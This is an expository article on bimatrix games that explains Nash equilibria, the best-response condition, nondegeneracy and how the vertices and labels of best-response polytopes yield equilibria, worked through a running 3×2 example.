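# Vertices of Best-Response Polytopes in Bimatrix Games and the Equilibria They Yield

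## Two-player games, mixed strategies and polytopes

A *bimatrix game* is a game between two players, each of whom picks one option from a finite list without seeing the other's choice. Two tables, one per player, give the payoffs. The usual solution concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies, possibly randomized, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The payoffs also define two flat-sided bodies, the *best-response polytopes*. In a typical game, each equilibrium corresponds to a pair of corners, one from each polytope, so questions such as how to find all the equilibria or how many a game can have become questions about corners.

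### Bimatrix games and mixed strategies

A bimatrix game (A, B) consists of two m × n matrices. The row player (player 1) chooses a row, and the column player (player 2) chooses a column. The entries of A and B in that row and column are the payoffs to the row player and the column player, respectively. Each player wants only to maximize their own payoff. In a *zero-sum* game, B = −A, so one player's gain is the other's loss, but in general the two matrices can be unrelated.

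The rows and columns are the players' *pure strategies*. The rows are numbered from 1 to m and the columns from m+1 to m+n, so a number alone identifies a strategy. The example throughout is a game with three rows and two columns. Its matrices, listed row by row, are A = ((3,3), (2,5), (0,6)) and B = ((3,2), (2,4), (3,0)). Each cell in the table below shows the row player's payoff first.

| | column 4 | column 5 |
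|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of a player's pure strategies. The row player's mixed strategy is a vector x of m nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, and the column player's is a vector y of n such numbers. A pure strategy is the special case in which one probability is 1. The *support* of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies to which it assigns positive probability.

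If the column player uses y, row i has the expected payoff (Ay)ᵢ, the average of row i of A weighted by the probabilities in y. If the row player uses x, their expected payoff is xᵀAy, the average of the row payoffs weighted by the probabilities in x, where the superscript T denotes the transpose. The column player's expected payoff is xᵀBy, and column j has the expected payoff (Bᵀx)ⱼ against x.

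Take x = (0, 1/2, 1/2) and y = (1/3, 2/3) in the example. The support of x consists of rows 2 and 3, and that of y of both columns. The three rows pay

Ay = (3·1/3 + 3·2/3, 2·1/3 + 5·2/3, 0·1/3 + 6·2/3) = (3, 4, 4),

so the row player expects 0·3 + 1/2·4 + 1/2·4 = 4. On the other side Bᵀx = (5/2, 2), and the column player expects 1/3·5/2 + 2/3·2 = 13/6.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) treats mixed strategies as points of a *simplex*, a shape in the family that begins with the line segment, the triangle and the tetrahedron. In the example, the row player's mixed strategies fill a triangle whose corners are the three pure rows, and the column player's fill a line segment between the two pure columns.

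### The best-response condition

A mixed strategy x of the row player is a *best response* to the column player's mixed strategy y if no other mixed strategy of the row player has a higher expected payoff against y. Best responses of the column player are defined in the same way. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x, y) in which each strategy is a best response to the other. Nash proved that every finite game, with any number of players, has at least one equilibrium, but his proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and gives no practical way to find one.

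Even checking a proposed equilibrium looks laborious at first, because a player has infinitely many mixed strategies to deviate to. The remedy is a criterion in the same paper by Nash, now known as the *best-response condition*. A mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy in its support is a best response. For the row player this reads

xᵢ > 0 implies (Ay)ᵢ = u, where u is the largest entry of Ay.

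The proof takes a few lines. Since the probabilities in x sum to 1, the expected payoff is

xᵀAy = Σ xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ = u − Σ xᵢ(u − (Ay)ᵢ).

Neither factor in the last sum can be negative, because xᵢ is a probability and u is at least as large as every (Ay)ᵢ. So xᵀAy never exceeds u. The row player can reach u by playing a row that attains the maximum, so u is the best-response payoff against y. Since the terms of the sum are nonnegative, x reaches u if and only if every term is zero, which means that (Ay)ᵢ = u for every row i with xᵢ > 0.

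We can now test in finitely many steps whether (x, y) is an equilibrium. We compute the m entries of Ay and the n entries of Bᵀx, and check that every pure strategy played with positive probability attains the maximum for its player. In the example, this takes five numbers. Against y = (1/3, 2/3), the rows have expected payoffs (3, 4, 4), so a mixed strategy of the row player is a best response if and only if it gives row 1 probability zero. The strategy x = (0, 1/2, 1/2) is therefore a best response to y. But (x, y) is not an equilibrium, because Bᵀx = (5/2, 2) and the column player puts probability 2/3 on column 5, which has a lower expected payoff than column 4.

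Strategies in the support must be best responses, but a best response need not be in the support. For example, playing row 2 alone is also a best response to y, even though row 3 gives the same payoff.

A player mixes two pure strategies in equilibrium only if they have the same expected payoff, and whether they do depends on the opponent's probabilities. Rows 2 and 3 have the same expected payoff when 2y₄ + 5y₅ = 6y₅, that is, when y₅ = 2y₄, which gives y = (1/3, 2/3). This calculation does not use the column player's own payoffs.

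These equations are linear because the game has only two players. With three players, the expected payoff of a pure strategy involves products of the two opponents' probabilities, and the polytope description no longer applies. In the simplified three-player poker game in Nash's paper, the only equilibrium involves a betting probability of (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. This number is irrational, so it cannot be part of the unique solution to a system of linear equations with whole-number coefficients.

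### Polytopes and their faces

The points that satisfy a linear inequality such as x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4 lie on a flat boundary or on one side of it. A *polytope* is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. The unit square, for instance, is defined by x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1.

An inequality is *binding* at a point if it holds there as an equality. No inequality binds at the centre of the square. At (1, 1/2), on the right edge, x₁ ≤ 1 binds, and at the corner (1, 1) both x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 bind. A *face* is the set of all points of the polytope at which some chosen inequalities bind. Choosing none gives the whole polytope, so the polytope is a face of itself.

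Faces are named by their dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move within them. A *vertex* is a face of dimension 0, a single point, and an *edge* has dimension 1. In a polytope of dimension d, a *facet* is a face of dimension d − 1, so the facets of a square are its four edges. The unit cube, defined by the six inequalities 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 in three variables, has six square facets, twelve edges and eight vertices. One of these inequalities binds in the interior of a facet, two in the interior of an edge and three at a vertex.

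Each binding inequality ordinarily removes one dimension, so it takes d of them to fix a point in d-dimensional space. A d-dimensional polytope is *simple* if every vertex lies on exactly d facets. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2024), in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, recall a more general fact: in a simple polytope, every face of dimension k lies on exactly d − k facets. The square and the cube are simple. A pyramid on a square base is not, since four triangular facets meet at its apex. Three of them are enough to fix the apex, and the fourth happens to pass through the same point. Tilting the fourth slightly splits the apex into two vertices joined by a short edge, each on three facets.

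More than d inequalities can also bind at a vertex of a simple d-dimensional polytope. For example, adding x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 to the four inequalities that define the unit square makes three inequalities bind at (1, 1). The new inequality is *redundant*, meaning that it excludes no point of the square. The extra binding inequality doesn't change the shape, but it matters in a best-response polytope, where each inequality represents a pure strategy.

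### Nondegenerate games

Degeneracy in games is the counterpart of the coincidence at the pyramid's apex. A bimatrix game is *nondegenerate* if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than pure strategies in its support. A pure strategy then has only one best response, and a mixture of two pure strategies has at most two pure best responses.

The example satisfies the definition. The row payoffs are (3, 2, 0) against column 4 and (3, 5, 6) against column 5, so each column has a unique best response. A mixture of both columns would violate the definition only if all three rows tied. Row 1 always gives 3, while row 3 gives 6y₅, which equals 3 only when y₅ = 1/2, and there row 2 gives 3.5. Each row of B has two different entries, so no pure row has two best responses, and a mixture of rows cannot have more than two because there are only two columns. If the first row of B were (3, 3)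 instead of (3, 2), row 1 would have both columns as best responses and the game would violate the definition.

Most of the theory assumes nondegeneracy, including recent work such as *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026), whose authors note that it holds *generically*. Generic payoffs are payoffs drawn at random from continuous distributions, and they give a nondegenerate game with probability one. To see why, suppose that x has k rows in its support and at least k + 1 best responses among the columns. Choose k + 1 of these columns and let v be the payoff they share. Each column j among them gives an equation

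Σ xᵢbᵢⱼ − v = 0,

where bᵢⱼ is the entry of B in row i and column j, and the sum runs over the k rows in the support. These are k + 1 equations in k + 1 unknowns, the k probabilities and v. All the right-hand sides are zero, so the system always has the useless solution in which every unknown is zero. It has another one, with probabilities that sum to 1, only if the determinant of its coefficients vanishes.

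For k = 1 the determinant is zero when two payoffs in one row of B are equal. For larger k, setting the determinant to zero gives a longer polynomial equation in the entries of B for each choice of rows and columns. Random payoffs from a continuous distribution satisfy any one of these equations with probability zero. Since there are finitely many choices, the probability that at least one equation holds is also zero. The same argument applies to A.

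A little random noise in the payoffs removes degeneracy, but degenerate games need not be rare in practice. In *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, von Stengel (2002) gives the example of games with several moves. When such a game is written as a pair of matrices, each row or column is a complete plan of action. Different plans often lead to the same outcome, so the same payoffs appear in several cells and create ties. In terms of the polytopes, a game is nondegenerate if and only if both polytopes are simple and no redundant inequality is binding at any point.

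### Origins of the polyhedral view

Geometry entered the study of general bimatrix games through the search for algorithms. It had been part of the theory of zero-sum games since the late 1940s, when John von Neumann and George Dantzig saw that solving such a game is a linear program, the problem of maximizing a linear function over a region bounded by linear inequalities. General bimatrix games do not reduce to a single linear program in this way. Vorob'ev's *Equilibrium Points in Bimatrix Games* (1958) gave an algorithm that computes all the equilibria of a bimatrix game, and Harold Kuhn simplified it in 1961. In 1964 Mangasarian published a method that he considered simpler than either, along with a computer program. The method finds the finitely many *extreme* equilibria, from which one can construct all the others.

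In the same year Lemke and Howson gave an algebraic proof that every bimatrix game has an equilibrium. The proof also gives a procedure for computing one and shows that a nondegenerate game has a finite and odd number of equilibria. Because the argument works over any ordered field, including the rational numbers, a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium in rational probabilities, unlike Nash's three-player poker game. Lloyd Shapley's *A Note on the Lemke-Howson Algorithm* (1974) gave a way to visualize the procedure. It marks each mixed strategy with *labels*, the numbers of the player's own unplayed pure strategies and of the opponent's pure best responses. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every number appears among their labels.

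## How payoffs define the two best-response polytopes

Shapley's labels depend on which pure strategies are best responses to a given mixed strategy. Plotting the payoffs shows where the best responses change, and rescaling this plot gives the polytopes.

### The upper envelope

In the running game, a mixed strategy of the column player is determined by y₅, because y₄ = 1 − y₅. Each row's expected payoff is therefore a straight line over the interval from 0 to 1. The payoff is 3 for row 1, 2 + 3y₅ for row 2 and 6y₅ for row 3. Von Stengel (2021) uses this game to introduce the construction in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*.

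At y₅ = 0 the three lines have heights 3, 2 and 0, so row 1 is the best response. Row 1 remains best until y₅ = 1/3, where rows 1 and 2 both give a payoff of 3. Row 2 is then best until y₅ = 2/3, where rows 2 and 3 both give 4. Row 3 is best from there to y₅ = 1, where its payoff is 6. The lines for rows 1 and 3 cross at y₅ = 1/2, below the line for row 2.

The *upper envelope* is the curve that follows whichever line is highest. In the example, it stays at 3, rises to 4 and then rises more steeply to 6. Its height at y is the best-response payoff against y, the number u in the best-response condition.

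The row player has three strategies, so the column player's payoffs lie over a triangle instead of an interval. Column 4 gives the column player 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, and column 5 gives 2x₁ + 4x₂. The graphs of these payoffs are planes that cross where 2x₂ = x₁ + 3x₃, along the segment from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (0, 3/5, 2/5). Column 5 is the best response on the side of the segment that contains pure row 2, and column 4 is the best response on the other side. The envelope has a valley along the segment.

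More columns can add more sheets to the envelope. In a 3 × 3 game from *Unit Vector Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2015), the columns have payoffs 3x₂, 2 and 4x₁, and the envelope has three sheets, one of them horizontal at height 2.

### The best-response polyhedra

A *polyhedron* is like a polytope, except that it may extend without limit. The *best-response polyhedra* consist of all the points on or above the two envelopes:

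P̄ = {(x, v) : x ≥ 0, 1ᵀx = 1, Bᵀx ≤ 1v}

Q̄ = {(y, u) : y ≥ 0, 1ᵀy = 1, Ay ≤ 1u}.

A 1 in front of a letter or a transpose sign stands for a column of ones. So 1ᵀy is the sum of the entries of y, and Ay ≤ 1u means that every entry of Ay is at most u. In the running game these inequalities are 3 ≤ u, 2y₄ + 5y₅ ≤ u and 6y₅ ≤ u.

Balko (2025) notes in *Algorithmic game theory* that the extra coordinate u is an upper bound on the row player's expected payoff against y. When at least one payoff inequality binds, u equals the best-response payoff, and the rows whose inequalities bind are the best responses.

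For the running game, Q̄ is the region of the plane on and above the envelope. Its sides are vertical half-lines that start at height 3 for y₅ = 0 and height 6 for y₅ = 1. The region is unbounded above because an upper bound on the payoff remains valid if we raise it.

### Dividing by the payoff

The payoff coordinate can be removed if it is always positive. Dividing Ay ≤ 1u by u and writing y′ for y/u gives Ay′ ≤ 1, with 1 now standing alone as the column of ones. The condition y ≥ 0 becomes y′ ≥ 0. The equation 1ᵀy = 1 becomes 1ᵀy′ = 1/u, which only says how to recover u from y′, so the description no longer needs it. Doing the same with x and v gives the best-response polytopes

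P = {x ≥ 0, Bᵀx ≤ 1} and Q = {y ≥ 0, Ay ≤ 1}.

These definitions follow the usual convention of reusing the letters x and y for the rescaled points. Below, a prime marks the rescaled point wherever both versions appear together.

For the running game, Q is a pentagon in the plane, with the inequalities

y₄ ≥ 0, y₅ ≥ 0, 3y₄ + 3y₅ ≤ 1, 2y₄ + 5y₅ ≤ 1, 6y₅ ≤ 1.

P is a solid with five facets in three dimensions, with the inequalities

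x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0, 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1, 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1.

At y = (1/3, 2/3), row 1 has a payoff of 3, and rows 2 and 3 tie at the best-response payoff of 4. Dividing y by 4 gives y′ = (1/12, 1/6), where the left-hand sides of the three payoff inequalities are 3/4, 1 and 1. Each left-hand side is a row's payoff as a fraction of the best-response payoff, so the right-hand side can be 1 for every strategy.

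Von Stengel's 2002 survey illustrates this step by placing Q̄ in space with u as the height and drawing a straight line from each of its points to the origin. Each line crosses the horizontal plane at height 1 in the point (y/u, 1), and these crossings trace out Q. This map is a *projective transformation*, like the one that turns a scene into a perspective drawing. It distorts lengths and angles but keeps flat faces flat.

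Q̄ has n + 1 coordinates, but the equation 1ᵀy = 1 confines it to n dimensions. Q has n coordinates and is n-dimensional, because the origin satisfies every payoff inequality strictly (0 < 1). As Ickstadt and colleagues point out, a short step from the origin along any of the n axes therefore stays inside Q. By the same argument, P has m dimensions.

### Whose payoffs define which polytope

P contains the row player's strategies, but its payoff inequalities come from B, the column player's matrix. Likewise, Q contains the column player's strategies and takes its payoff inequalities from A, the row player's matrix. Q uses A because its points must show which rows are best responses to the column player's strategies, and that depends on the row player's payoffs.

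The textbook chapter *Best response polytopes* gives an example in which a Leaker chooses how to smuggle out data (by USB drive, personal email or cloud storage) and a Defender chooses what to monitor. The Leaker's polytope has the inequality x₁/7 + x₂/3 + 4x₃/9 ≤ 1, whose coefficients are the Defender's chances of detecting each method by monitoring the organization's devices. The Leaker's own chances of success appear only in the Defender's polytope.

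Oyama (2016), in *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic Form II*, uses the same matrix A as the running game but a different B, with rows (3,2), (2,6) and (3,1). Q is therefore the same pentagon, and only P changes.

After rescaling, P includes every mixed strategy of the row player, even those that are never a best response to anything. Its boundary records the column player's best responses to these strategies. The name "best-response polytope" can also suggest that P is the set of the row player's best responses. The textbook chapter opens with a description of this kind, although its formal definition, like the one above, includes all of the row player's mixed strategies.

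### From a point back to a strategy

Every point of Q except the origin leads back to a mixed strategy. Given y′ ≠ 0, the inverse of the rescaling is

u = 1/(1ᵀy′), y = y′u.

Dividing y′ by the sum of its entries gives the strategy y, and the reciprocal of that sum is the payoff u. For y′ = (1/12, 1/6), the sum is 1/4, so u = 4 and y = (1/3, 2/3), as before. In the data-leak game, one vertex of the Defender's polytope is (25/67, 40/67, 28/67). Its entries sum to 93/67, so the Defender's strategy is (25/93, 40/93, 28/93) and the Leaker's best-response payoff, here a probability of success, is 67/93, or about 0.72. The sum exceeds 1 because the payoff is below 1.

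In both cases the scaling factor equals the opponent's best-response payoff, but only because a payoff inequality binds at the point. At y′ = (1/10, 1/10) in the running game, the left-hand sides of the payoff inequalities are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, so none binds. Rescaling gives y = (1/2, 1/2) and u = 5, but the best-response payoff against this strategy is only 3.5. Each mixed strategy of the column player corresponds to one ray from the origin, because all points on a ray have the same proportions. Moving outward along the ray through y′ lowers u until the ray reaches the boundary of Q at (1/7, 1/7), where the inequality of row 2 binds and u = 3.5. In general, the point where a ray leaves Q gives the best-response payoff and the best responses to that strategy.

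The rescaling preserves binding constraints. For positive u, (Ay)ᵢ = u holds exactly when (Ay′)ᵢ = 1, and yⱼ = 0 holds exactly when y′ⱼ = 0. A face of Q̄ therefore becomes a face of Q with the same binding inequalities and labels.

The origin is the only point of Q with no counterpart in Q̄, because its entries sum to 0 and we can't rescale them to sum to 1. As u grows without limit, y/u approaches the origin. In the running game, the two vertical half-lines at the sides of Q̄ become the two edges of the pentagon that meet at the origin. At the origin, all the nonnegativity constraints bind and none of the payoff inequalities does. The same holds for P̄ and P.

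### When the polytopes are bounded

So far the payoff coordinate has been positive, as it is in the running game. In general, the condition for the construction to work is that both players' best-response payoffs are always positive. Von Stengel proves in his 2021 exposition that Q is bounded if and only if the row player's best-response payoff is positive against every mixed strategy y, and that P is bounded if and only if the column player's best-response payoff is positive against every x.

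Consider Q first when the payoffs are always positive. The upper envelope is a continuous function on a closed and bounded set, so it has a lowest height u₀, which is positive. Take a nonzero point y′ of Q, let s be the sum of its entries, and let y = y′/s be the corresponding strategy. Since Ay′ ≤ 1, every row's payoff against y is at most 1/s. The best-response payoff is therefore at most 1/s, and it is at least u₀, so s ≤ 1/u₀. Since the entries of y′ are nonnegative and their sum is at most 1/u₀, Q is bounded.

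Conversely, suppose that some mixed strategy y has a best-response payoff of zero or less. Then every entry of Ay is at most 0, and so is every entry of A(ty) for every positive t. All the points ty therefore satisfy the inequalities of Q, so Q contains a ray and is unbounded. The proof for P is the same with Bᵀ in place of A.

In the running game, the row player's best-response payoff is at least 3, so the entries of a point of Q sum to at most 1/3. The column player's best-response payoff has a minimum of 12/5 at x = (0, 3/5, 2/5), the end of the fold in the envelope, so the entries of a point of P sum to at most 5/12.

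Best-response payoffs are positive whenever A and Bᵀ have no negative entries and no all-zero column. Any y puts positive probability on some column of A, and a row with a positive entry in that column has a positive expected payoff. The running game meets this condition even though both matrices contain a zero. The condition is not necessary. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has negative entries, yet against any mixed strategy at least one row has an expected payoff of at least 1/2. A positive entry in each column is not enough if negative entries are allowed. With rows (1, −2) and (−2, 1), both rows have an expected payoff of −1/2 against an even mixture, and Q contains every point (t, t) with t ≥ 0.

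### Adding a constant to the payoffs

If a game fails the condition, adding a large enough constant α to every entry of A makes them all positive. Because the probabilities in y sum to 1, this raises every row's expected payoff against any y by α, so the best responses and equilibria stay the same. A separate constant does the same for B.

Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, recalls that a player's best responses stay the same if we multiply all of that player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant that can depend on the opponent's strategy. For example, paying the row player 10 dollars extra whenever the column player picks the third column does not change which row is best. Tewolde proves that no other transformation that works on each player's payoffs cell by cell preserves the equilibria of every game, although other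 changes may preserve the equilibria of a particular game.

Adding α slides the polyhedron Q̄ upward by α without altering it in any other way. The effect on Q is less simple, because each point is now divided by u + α instead of u. Ickstadt and colleagues write the resulting map from the old polytope to the new one as

y′ ↦ y′ / (1 + α·1ᵀy′).

To check that it preserves the binding constraints, multiply the new inequality for row i by the denominator. This gives

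(Ay′)ᵢ + α·1ᵀy′ ≤ 1 + α·1ᵀy′.

The terms with α cancel, leaving the old inequality (Ay′)ᵢ ≤ 1, so one binds exactly when the other does.

In the running game, adding 1 to every entry of A multiplies the vertex (1/12, 1/6) by 4/5, moving it to (1/15, 2/15). It multiplies the vertex (1/3, 0), where the payoff is 3, by 3/4, moving it to (1/4, 0). Since the factors differ, the new pentagon is not a smaller copy of the old one. The edge for row 3, which was horizontal when the inequality was 6y₅ ≤ 1, now slopes because the inequality is y₄ + 7y₅ ≤ 1, but it still meets the same two edges.

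Subtracting a constant from the payoffs can make Q unbounded without changing the game's equilibria. If we subtract 3 from every entry of A, the rows become (0, 0), (−1, 2) and (−3, 3). Column 4 then gives the row player a best-response payoff of 0, so Q is unbounded along the y₄ axis. This is inconvenient, but it does not prevent us from finding equilibria. As von Stengel notes in the 2002 survey, Lemke and Howson assumed that all payoffs were negative. Their polyhedra were unbounded, and their procedure started from the vertex at the end of an unbounded edge.

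Since the choice of constant doesn't matter, neither do the exact lengths and angles of the polytopes. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* makes the general point that knowing which vertices lie on which facets is enough to find the equilibria. This also makes it possible to construct a game from a suitable pair of polytopes.

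## What the binding constraints at a vertex say about a strategy

A best-response polytope has one inequality for each pure strategy in the game. The inequalities that bind at a vertex therefore identify a set of pure strategies, and in a nondegenerate game this set determines the mixed strategy at the vertex.

### Labels and their two meanings

Each inequality of P and Q has the number of a pure strategy. In P, xᵢ ≥ 0 has the number of row i, and (Bᵀx)ⱼ ≤ 1 has the number of column j. In Q, (Ay)ᵢ ≤ 1 has the number of row i, and yⱼ ≥ 0 has the number of column j. A *label* of a point is the number of an inequality that binds there. In P, a row's label means that the row is unplayed, and a column's label means that the column is a best response. In Q, a row's label means that the row is a best response, and a column's label means that the column is unplayed.

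| | label i of a row | label j of a column |
|---|---|---|
| point x of P | row i is unplayed: xᵢ = 0 | column j is a best response to x: (Bᵀx)ⱼ = 1 |
| point y of Q | row i is a best response to y: (Ay)ᵢ = 1 | column j is unplayed: yⱼ = 0 |

For example, label 2 on a point of P means that the row player never plays row 2. On a point of Q, it means that row 2 is a best response to the column player's mixture.

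As Oyama points out, a point's coordinates show only the labels for the player's own strategies. In the running game, the point (0, 1/4, 1/6) of P has label 1 because its first coordinate is 0. Finding its other labels requires the column payoffs, which we compute from B. These are 2·1/4 + 3·1/6 = 1 for column 4 and 4·1/4 = 1 for column 5, so the point also has labels 4 and 5.

Shapley labeled the mixed strategies without rescaling them. For the row player in the running game, this gives a triangle whose sides have labels 1, 2 and 3, each opposite the corner for the pure row of the same number. Columns 4 and 5 tie along a segment that has both labels and separates a region with label 4 from a region with label 5. The three corners and the two ends of the segment are the only points of the triangle with three labels. After rescaling, these five points are the vertices of P other than the origin.

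### The number of labels at a vertex

In a nondegenerate m × n game, the vertices of P are exactly the points with m labels, and the vertices of Q are exactly the points with n labels.

No point of P has more than m labels. If x ≠ 0 has a support I of k rows, it has m − k labels for the unplayed rows. By nondegeneracy, at most k columns are best responses to x, so x has at most m labels in all. The origin has only the m row labels.

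A vertex has at least m labels. Suppose fewer than m inequalities bind at a point x in P. Treated as equations, they are too few to determine m unknowns, so they hold along a line through x. The other inequalities are strict at x, so a short piece of this line on both sides of x stays inside P. The same inequalities bind all along that piece, so x is not a vertex.

Oyama explains why only vertices have m labels. If a point with m labels were not a vertex, it would lie on a face of dimension 1 or more on which the m corresponding inequalities all bind. That face has a vertex, where at least one more inequality must bind. This vertex would have at least m + 1 labels, which is impossible.

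A vertex with k rows in its support therefore has m − k labels for unplayed rows and exactly k labels for best-response columns. Let J be the set of these k columns. The game has only n columns, so k cannot exceed n. In the running game, no vertex of P uses all three rows.

Points that are not vertices have fewer labels. In a nondegenerate game, the points of P that share a given set of s labels, if there are any, form a face of dimension m − s. Von Stengel's 2002 survey lists this property among the equivalent definitions of nondegeneracy.

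In the running game, an even mixture of the three rows corresponds to the point (1/8, 1/8, 1/8) of P. There column 4 gives 1 and column 5 gives 3/4, so the point's only label is 4 and it lies inside a facet. The strategy (6/19, 9/19, 4/19) corresponds to (1/8, 3/16, 1/12), where columns 4 and 5 both give 1. Both are best responses, so the point has labels 4 and 5 and lies on an edge. Nearby strategies along that edge have the same two labels, so these labels don't determine the probabilities, whereas the labels of a vertex do.

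### From labels to probabilities

Take a vertex x of P with support I and set of best responses J. The rows outside I have probability zero, so only the k coordinates in I are unknown. Write x_I for the vector of these coordinates and B_IJ for the k × k submatrix of B with rows I and columns J. The k best-response inequalities bind, which gives

B_IJᵀ x_I = 1.

This is a system of k equations in k unknowns, and its solution is

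x_I = (B_IJᵀ)⁻¹ 1, with payoff v = 1/(1ᵀx_I).

The inverse exists because x is a vertex. If the submatrix were singular, there would be a nonzero vector z with B_IJᵀz = 0. Moving x_I a little in the direction of z or −z would preserve every binding equation, so x would be the midpoint of a segment in P.

The number v is the column player's payoff. A vertex of P does not determine the row player's payoff, which depends on what the column player does.

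The formula for Q is the same, with A instead of B. If the column player uses the columns in J and the best responses are the rows in I, then y_J = (A_IJ)⁻¹ 1 and u = 1/(1ᵀy_J).

The point a = (0, 1/4, 1/6) has labels 1, 4 and 5. Row 1 is unplayed, so I = {2, 3} and J = {4, 5}, and the submatrix B_IJ has rows (2, 4) and (3, 0). The equations are

2x₂ + 3x₃ = 1 (column 4)

4x₂ = 1 (column 5).

The equation for column 5 gives x₂ = 1/4, and then the equation for column 4 gives x₃ = 1/6. The two entries sum to 5/12, so v = 12/5 and the strategy is (0, 3/5, 2/5). As a check, the payoff against this strategy is 2·3/5 + 3·2/5 = 12/5 for column 4 and 4·3/5 = 12/5 for column 5.

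One can also solve for the probabilities directly, without rescaling. Milchtaich and Ostrowski do this in *On Some Saddle Point Matrices and Applications to Completely Mixed Equilibrium* for games with as many rows as columns in which both players use all their strategies. They treat the payoff as another unknown and add the equation that the probabilities sum to 1. Cramer's rule then gives the solution in closed form, using determinants.

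The same calculation works for the submatrix at a vertex. Write C for B_IJᵀ, Cᵢ for C with the column of row i replaced by ones, and D for the sum of the determinants det Cᵢ. Then

xᵢ = det Cᵢ / D and v = det C / D.

For a, the matrix C has rows (2, 3) and (4, 0), so det C = −12, while det C₂ = −3 and det C₃ = −2. Dividing these determinants by D = −5 again gives the probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 and the payoff 12/5.

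These formulas remain valid when det C = 0, provided that D is not zero. The payoff is then 0, a case that the polytopes exclude. For example, if C has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), replacing either column with ones gives a determinant of 2. Each strategy therefore has probability 1/2 and the payoff is 0, although C has no inverse.

Closed formulas are also useful when a payoff is unknown, as Milchtaich and Ostrowski note. Suppose that the column player gets t instead of 4 in row 2 and column 5. The strategy at a becomes

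(0, 3/(t + 1), (t − 2)/(t + 1)), with payoff 3t/(t + 1).

As t falls from 4 to 2, the probability of row 3 shrinks to zero, and a moves towards the vertex of pure row 2, reaching it at t = 2. Below 2, the formula gives row 3 a negative probability, so the vertex a no longer exists.

### Pure and mixed vertices

The number k of strategies in the support sorts the vertices of P.

At the origin, k = 0 and the submatrix is empty.

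Vertices with k = 1 are pure strategies and lie on the coordinate axes. On the axis of row i, the payoff inequalities reduce to bᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ 1 for each column j. The largest entry in the row gives the tightest limit, so the vertex is at xᵢ = 1/maxⱼ bᵢⱼ, and this largest entry is the payoff. In the running game, the rows of B have maxima 3, 4 and 3, so these vertices are at distances 1/3, 1/4 and 1/3 from the origin. A pure strategy has only one best response in a nondegenerate game, so each axis has exactly one such vertex. P therefore always has m pure vertices, and Q has n.

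Vertices with k ≥ 2 are mixed strategies, at which k columns tie for the best payoff. The support does not always identify the vertex. In the running game, the polytope Q has two vertices at which the column player uses both columns. Rows 1 and 2 tie for the best payoff at one of them, and rows 2 and 3 tie at the other. Some supports belong to no vertex. If the row player uses only rows 1 and 3, column 4 always gives the column player 3 and column 5 gives at most 2, so the two columns can't tie.

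In the data-leak game from the textbook chapter *Best response polytopes*, the Leaker's polytope has eight vertices, one for each subset of the three smuggling methods, including the empty set. The vertex (160/91, 135/91, 0) has labels 3, 5 and 6. Label 3 means that the Leaker doesn't use cloud storage, and labels 5 and 6 mean that email filtering and cloud auditing are both best responses for the Defender. The entries sum to 295/91. Dividing by this sum gives the strategy (32/59, 27/59, 0), and the reciprocal of the sum, 91/295 or about 0.31, is the detection probability.

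The inequalities that don't bind show how far the other columns fall short of a best response. At this vertex, the left-hand side of the inequality for monitoring devices is 475/637, so that option detects the Leaker about 75 percent as often as either best response. The difference between 1 and the left-hand side is the *slack* of the inequality. The slack times the payoff v is the amount the column player would lose by using that column instead of a best response.

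Von Stengel's 2002 survey uses slack variables to express labels algebraically. Adding a vector s of slacks turns the inequalities Bᵀx ≤ 1 into the equations Bᵀx + s = 1, with all variables nonnegative. Each label of a point then corresponds to a variable that equals zero. In the running game, P has two equations in the five variables x₁, x₂, x₃, s₄ and s₅. Setting three variables to zero leaves two equations for the other two. The variables x₁, s₄ and s₅ are zero at a.

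### The vertices of the running game

P has six vertices. Four are the origin and the three pure strategies. The other two are a, calculated above, and b, where the row player mixes rows 1 and 2 so that both columns give the column player the same payoff.

| vertex of P | labels | row player's strategy | column player's payoff v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | none | none |
| (1/3, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
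| (0, 1/4, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 1, 0) | 4 |
| (0, 0, 1/3) | 1, 2, 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| a = (0, 1/4, 1/6) | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 12/5 |
| b = (1/4, 1/8, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 8/3 |

The five vertices of Q are the corners of the pentagon.

| vertex of Q | labels | column player's strategy | row player's payoff u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = (0, 0) | 4, 5 | none | none |
| (1/3, 0) | 1, 5 | (1, 0) | 3 |
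| d = (2/9, 1/9) | 1, 2 | (2/3, 1/3) | 3 |
| c = (1/12, 1/6) | 2, 3 | (1/3, 2/3) | 4 |
| (0, 1/6) | 3, 4 | (0, 1) | 6 |

The labels also determine the shape of each polytope, because the vertices with a given label are the corners of one facet. In P, labels 1, 3 and 4 each appear at four vertices, and labels 2 and 5 each appear at three. P therefore has three four-sided facets and two triangular ones, arranged as a triangular prism. The triangles share no vertex, since no vertex has both label 2 and label 5. This means column 5 is a best response only if the row player uses row 2, since otherwise column 4 gives the column player a higher payoff.

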